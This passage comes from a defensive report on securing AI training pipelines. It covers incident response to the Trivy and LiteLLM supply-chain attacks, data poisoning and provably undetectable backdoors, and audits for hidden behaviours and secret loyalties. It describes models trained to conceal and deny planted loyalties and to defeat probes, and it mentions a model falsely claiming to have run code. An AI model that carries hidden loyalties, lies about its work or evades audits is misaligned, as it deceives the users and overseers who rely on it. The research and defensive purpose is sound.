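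In many systems, versions branch instead of forming a single line. The search still works along the ancestors of version 64, but every other descendant of version 23 is also suspect. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, every version in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent, so the developer should keep the suspect versions as evidence but stop the system from selecting them as parents. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also uses evidence from different lineages to guide its changes. This might let a payload cross between branches, so the records should list each version's parent and any other versions that influenced the change.

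### Respond to suspected tampering

Timing needs the same care when attackers may still have access to the developer's systems. The maintainers of Trivy, the scanner through which attackers probably reached LiteLLM in March 2026, tried to remove an intruder and failed. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first break-in to late February, when attackers took a powerful access token from a misconfigured automated job. The maintainers disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced credentials, but some credentials still worked, and the attackers used them to publish malicious releases on 19 March. On 22 March, the attackers published two more malicious container images and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

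The developer should first isolate the affected systems by disconnecting them from the network, pausing self-modification and stopping the deployment of new versions. Engineers should leave the machines on for now, because turning them off erases whatever is in memory.

Next, investigators should copy the memory, disks, logs and current version of the agent to storage that the affected accounts can't reach. They need to work quickly because attackers may delete records to hide what they did. The next step shouldn't wait until every disk has been copied, since isolation doesn't stop someone from using a stolen credential on another machine.

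The developer should then revoke all credentials at the same time. *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (GitHub, 2026), the project's advisory, reports that the maintainers had replaced theirs over a few days, and that the attackers may have used a token that was still valid to steal the new credentials as they appeared. According to Aqua's own, slightly different explanation, the replacement was incomplete and some old credentials were never revoked.

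Suppose a developer has 40 credentials and replaces ten a day, and an attacker holds the 35th, which can read all the others. By the time the developer replaces it on the fourth day, the attacker may have copied 34 new credentials. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* therefore recommends revoking every credential before issuing any replacements. The developer also needs a complete inventory, including accounts on outside services, because a credential missing from the list won't be revoked. The attackers published the later Trivy images with Docker Hub credentials that they had obtained separately.

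Revoking everything at once will probably interrupt training. At the $20,000 an hour in the earlier example, a six-hour stop would cost $120,000, far less than repeating a $43.2 million run. OpenAI replaced its certificates after the TanStack attack even though it had found no misuse.

Once the attackers are locked out, investigators can look for the last clean state, but dates can mislead them. Trivy's attackers copied the authors and dates of old changes onto their malicious ones, though the forgeries lacked GitHub's signatures and were recorded as following a change from March 2026. The signature on Trivy 0.69.2, which Aqua lists as safe, dates from 1 March. It shows that nobody altered the release on 19 March, but the attackers had first broken in before it was signed, so the date alone can't show that the release was clean.

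The developer should then rebuild from that state instead of deleting only the malicious files. On engineers' own computers, the malicious Trivy release installed a second program that kept checking for new commands and would have remained after Trivy was removed. Researchers at the security company Sonatype, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, said that rebuilding from a known clean state may often be the safest choice. Aqua had such a state for its commercial product, which it built on separate systems and updated with changes from the public version only after a delay and a security review. Aqua found no sign that the attack had reached that product.

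After the rebuild, the developer has to decide what to do with everything the affected versions produced (versions 23–64 in the earlier example).

| Affected work | How well people can check it | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Fairly well, but slowly | Review it, and rewrite anything in the trusted base |
| Test results | Well | Repeat the tests with a clean version |
| Memories and skills | Partly | Delete those saved after version 22 |
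| Training data | Poorly | Discard it |
| Models trained with that code or data | Poorly | Retrain them, or keep them out of further development until they pass tests for tampering |

Managers may resist discarding a model that cost millions and appears to work. They should make this decision with someone who had no part in training it, and record their reasons for keeping anything suspect.

Finally, the developer should tell anyone who might be affected which versions were malicious, when they were available and which credentials to replace. Early statements may need correcting. Aqua said the 19 March attack was contained about three hours after it began, but according to the advisory, Trivy's GitHub plug-in was exposed for about 12 hours. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, the maintainer itaysk (2026) apologised for failing to protect the project and for not responding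 as effectively as the team should have, and described a full reset of credentials and reviews by outside experts.

Disclosure protects other developers only if they act on it. Aqua published guidance for users of the Trivy scanner on 20 March. If the scanner took LiteLLM's publishing credentials, as LiteLLM believes, those credentials still worked four days later.

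## Test a trained model for tampering

A model can be compromised even when the developer has clean code, matching builds and complete records. An attacker can poison the loss calculation and restore the original code after the run, and a poisoned document can pass every approved step of data preparation. The harmful code or data may be gone before anyone looks, but its effect remains in the weights. The finished model therefore needs its own tests, which are good at exposing crude damage but much less reliable at finding hidden behaviour.

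### Lost capability and replaced weights

Developers usually record the validation loss, the model's error on text kept out of training, whenever they save a checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne point out that crude damage is easy to detect. Adding random noise to the weights pushes the loss well above the logged value, and setting weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern of zeros in the file. An engineer can reload a checkpoint, recalculate its loss and compare it with the log. Benchmarks are a useful second check because they may reveal damage to one skill that barely affects the average loss.

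If an attacker replaces a model with a tampered one trained elsewhere, the replacement's hash won't match the original's signed hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend comparing the hashes periodically on the machines that serve the model. This check is harder during training because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare against.

None of this detects a small, deliberate change made before the developer signs the file. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a particular politician in certain conversations. On ordinary conversations, the models' predictions differed from the originals' by less than 0.006 nats per token (nats are the usual unit of loss). A difference that small would probably go unnoticed on a loss curve, since the two optimizers that Tilde Research compared gave losses 0.05 apart.

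### How little poisoned data a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received more clean text, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added documents that taught a simple backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though they made up only roughly one token in a million for the largest model. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

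Gibberish is easy to teach, and users would quickly notice it. The result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to insert subtle security flaws, or that the number needed stays the same for models far larger than 13 billion weights. Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that complicated behaviour needs more data. A backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed reply worked every time after training on fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty to a politician needed about 60,000 training conversations, including examples of when to behave normally, and appeared in only about 70% of suitable conversations.

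Even a very good filter may not remove enough poisoned text. Banerjee and Aarne assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each have to reach the model, and that a filter catches 99.9% of them:

250 × 1,150 ÷ 0.001 = 287.5 million tokens

The attacker would have to publish about 250,000 documents, which is only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. That is a lot of work for one person, but the Pravda network has already published millions of articles. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model that size, which nobody has tested. If a stricter filter wrongly removed 1% of the clean text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

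Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 conversations from a dataset in which 12.5% were poisoned. It gave seven the highest level of concern, and five of those were poisoned. The sample should have contained about 12 poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably missed more than half at that threshold. When 3.125% of the data was poisoned, it flagged three conversations, one of which was poisoned. The poisoned conversations encouraged political violence, so they were easier to recognise than the harmless-looking data in *Phantom Transfer*. The monitor would also have to read an entire dataset to find 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions.

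Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing filters by planting samples that the filters should catch. This can reveal that somebody has replaced or weakened a filter, but not how well the filter handles a new kind of poisoned data.

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Some backdoors in classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) are impossible to find in practice. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They called a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test could distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than chance.

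One of their constructions adds a signature check to any classifier. If the input contains a valid digital signature made with the attacker's private key, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. The proof therefore assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which most software security already relies on. Someone who can examine the network's structure might still notice the check.

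Another construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The proof covers a much narrower class of models, which use random numbers for their first layer and learn only how to combine the results. The attacker chooses numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. In the main version, finding the pattern would require solving continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer.

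The stronger result means that no practical test can catch every backdoor in every kind of model. Nobody has proved it for language models trained in the usual way, and it doesn't imply that a typical backdoor is undetectable. This construction is easier to prevent than to detect, because the attacker has to control the random numbers, and it would fail if a separate, trusted program chose them.

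### Question the model

The simplest way to look for hidden behaviour is to talk to the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained each version not to admit its behaviour. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers told an auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that each model had a hidden behaviour, but not which one, and allowed it ten guesses.

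The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation. The rate rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had another model write varied texts for the suspect model to continue. On the hardest group of models to audit, its success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools.

The agent's success also depended on how often the behaviour appeared. It identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. It rarely identified the behaviour in models that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. One tool made these models generate the user's messages as well as their own. The models generated messages from users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the less resistant versions.

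These rates don't cover false alarms, because every model in the test had something to find. A developer also needs to know how often the agent would flag a clean model. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger auditor might find more.

Lamerton and Roger tested how much an auditor needs to know in advance. Their models, based on Alibaba's Qwen, encouraged users who held extreme views that would benefit a chosen politician to take extreme action. They tried five kinds of prompt, with 30 answers for each. For the most successful kind, the table gives the share of answers that exposed the model's loyalty to the politician. In the diluted models, poisoned conversations made up 3% to 12.5% of the training data.

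| What the auditor knew | Three main models | Three diluted models |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| They can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty, but not the politician | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 10–17% | 0–3% |

The percentages in the last row are for single answers, so the results for the main models are more encouraging than they look. If 10% of answers expose a loyalty and the answers are independent, 30 answers have about a 96% chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.9³⁰). After the researchers checked the results by hand, there were no false alarms for the untrained models. An auditor who suspected the right politician would therefore probably have caught the main models. The diluted models were much harder to catch. Two of them exposed the loyalty in only one of 150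 answers each, and the third in none, although the loyalty still appeared in 56–65% of suitable conversations.

Methods that work on one kind of secret can fail on another. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested models that hid facts such as the user's gender, and got the best results by writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting it continue. The same technique exposed none of Lamerton and Roger's main models, even when the auditor knew the politician's name.

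*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes how to make hidden behaviour easier to see by training another model on the suspect model's output and questioning the new model instead. An auditor given only three answers described the hidden behaviour at least partly in 78% of trials with the new models and 38% with the originals. But with 50 answers, the auditor identified the exact behaviour more often in the originals (62% against 49%). The method also produced false alarms. When the prompt forbade a model to deny having goals, the auditor rarely concluded that a model without hidden behaviour was clean.

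All these rates depend on how the researchers made their test models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a strong correlation (0.79) between how readily a test model talked about its planted bias and how successful an audit was. A real attacker's model might reveal its backdoor less readily, so an audit might find fewer than 58% of real backdoors.

### Look inside the model

An auditor with access to the model's weights can use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The auditor trains the probe on examples of honest and deceptive answers, then applies it to new ones. Unlike an interview, this method doesn't require the model to answer truthfully.

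*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that most of its probes scored above 0.90 on the largest models. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even 0.90 may be too low for routine monitoring. If the ratings of honest and deceptive answers follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with that score would catch only about 30% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. When deception is rare, nearly all of the probe's warnings would be false.

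Researchers also can't be sure what their probes detect. *Did you lie?* (2026) argues that many test models may have learned only to give certain replies to certain inputs, without any hidden belief for a probe to find. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) shows that training can make a model defeat a probe, and recommends combining probes with other checks.

Access to the training data also seems to help. In 2025, Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find a hidden objective in a model. The three teams with access to the weights and data succeeded, helped by finding the small part of the data that produced the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts, failed.

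### Compare it with an earlier checkpoint

A developer has earlier versions of the same model, which an outside auditor often lacks. Banerjee and Aarne recommend running automated tests at every checkpoint. If a new behaviour appears between two checkpoints, engineers know which code and data to examine. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an agent inferred the subject of the training data much more accurately by comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning than by prompting the model.

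Earlier checkpoints could also serve as controls for a newer test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a suspect model on open examples of a behaviour while allowing only a small share of its trainable weights to change. They then calculate:

recovered behaviour = (score after training a small share) ÷ (score after training them all)

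A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer changes to show it openly, so it should score higher than a clean model. For example, Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, and after training with 5% of the weights, it scored 0.64 for this behaviour. It scored 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search of prompts had never found in it.

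The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from a clean one. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger and only has to guess roughly what the behaviour is. However, Kane and colleagues chose models that showed their behaviour clearly, and the model loyal to Russia wasn't among them. The researchers also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

Comparing checkpoints may show nothing unusual if the earlier one already has the backdoor.

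### How serious are secret loyalties?

Most of these tests look for behaviour that the attacker specified in advance. A model with a broad secret loyalty would judge for itself when and how to help its principal, the person or organisation it serves. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains why some existing tools may not work on such a model. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a trigger by finding the smallest change to an input that produces each possible answer. If the model acts on its own judgement, there may be no such trigger.

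*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that researchers are neglecting secret loyalties. It cites the discovery in July 2025 that Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended, so the case shows what a secret loyalty might look like, but not that anyone has planted one. Kwon and colleagues' summary of the paper, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, finds weaknesses in data filters, behavioural tests, interpretability and monitoring. An attacker with access to training could also corrupt the monitor. In one experiment, 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier.

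Banerjee also expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years. But he argues that they are easier to defend against than misalignment, where a model develops harmful goals that nobody intended. Someone has to plant a loyalty, and catching that person makes another attempt less likely. The loyalty also has to benefit a principal, and Banerjee thinks about 25 principals deserve high priority, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training.

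Kwon and colleagues agree that having a specific principal helps defenders. They differ from Banerjee mainly in stressing the gaps in today's defences, whereas he stresses advantages that defenders could use but mostly haven't tested. Experiments could show how much those advantages help.

| Banerjee's argument | Reason for doubt | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors can test each likely principal | Each one needs tests in many situations | Give auditors 25 names and an unlabelled mix of loyal and clean models |
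| Defenders can copy the attack and learn to recognise its traces | An attacker may use another method | Test a detector on loyalties that a different team planted |
| Models from different companies can check one another | The companies may share poisoned data | Measure how often clean models notice a loyal model's biased work |
| An attacker will probably have to instruct an AI researcher in plain language | The attacker may not need AI help, or may control the monitor | Have authorised staff attempt a harmless version and see who notices |

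The experiment with 25 names would probably be the most informative. Sending 150 prompts about each name would take 3,750 answers, and 2,000 names would take 300,000, which a large developer could easily afford. These prompts would probably have caught Lamerton and Roger's main models, but might well have missed the diluted ones. To catch those, auditors might also have to guess the condition that activates the loyalty. If they tried 40 possible conditions and ran 20 automated conversations for each combination of name and condition, 25 names would require 20,000 conversations and 2,000 names would require 1.6 million. Lamerton and Roger consider such an exhaustive search too expensive.

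The test should include broad loyalties as well as narrow ones. A broadly loyal model might be easier to catch because it has more opportunities to act, or harder because it can wait until it is unlikely to be caught. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests that the model's reasoning about whether to act might leave traces in its activations even when it does nothing. Researchers could begin with a test model from *Telling FIBS* that steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so. If auditors caught nearly all the loyal models and seldom accused the clean ones, Banerjee's case would be much stronger. If they missed most of the loyal models, developers would have to depend mainly on keeping attackers away from the training data and code.
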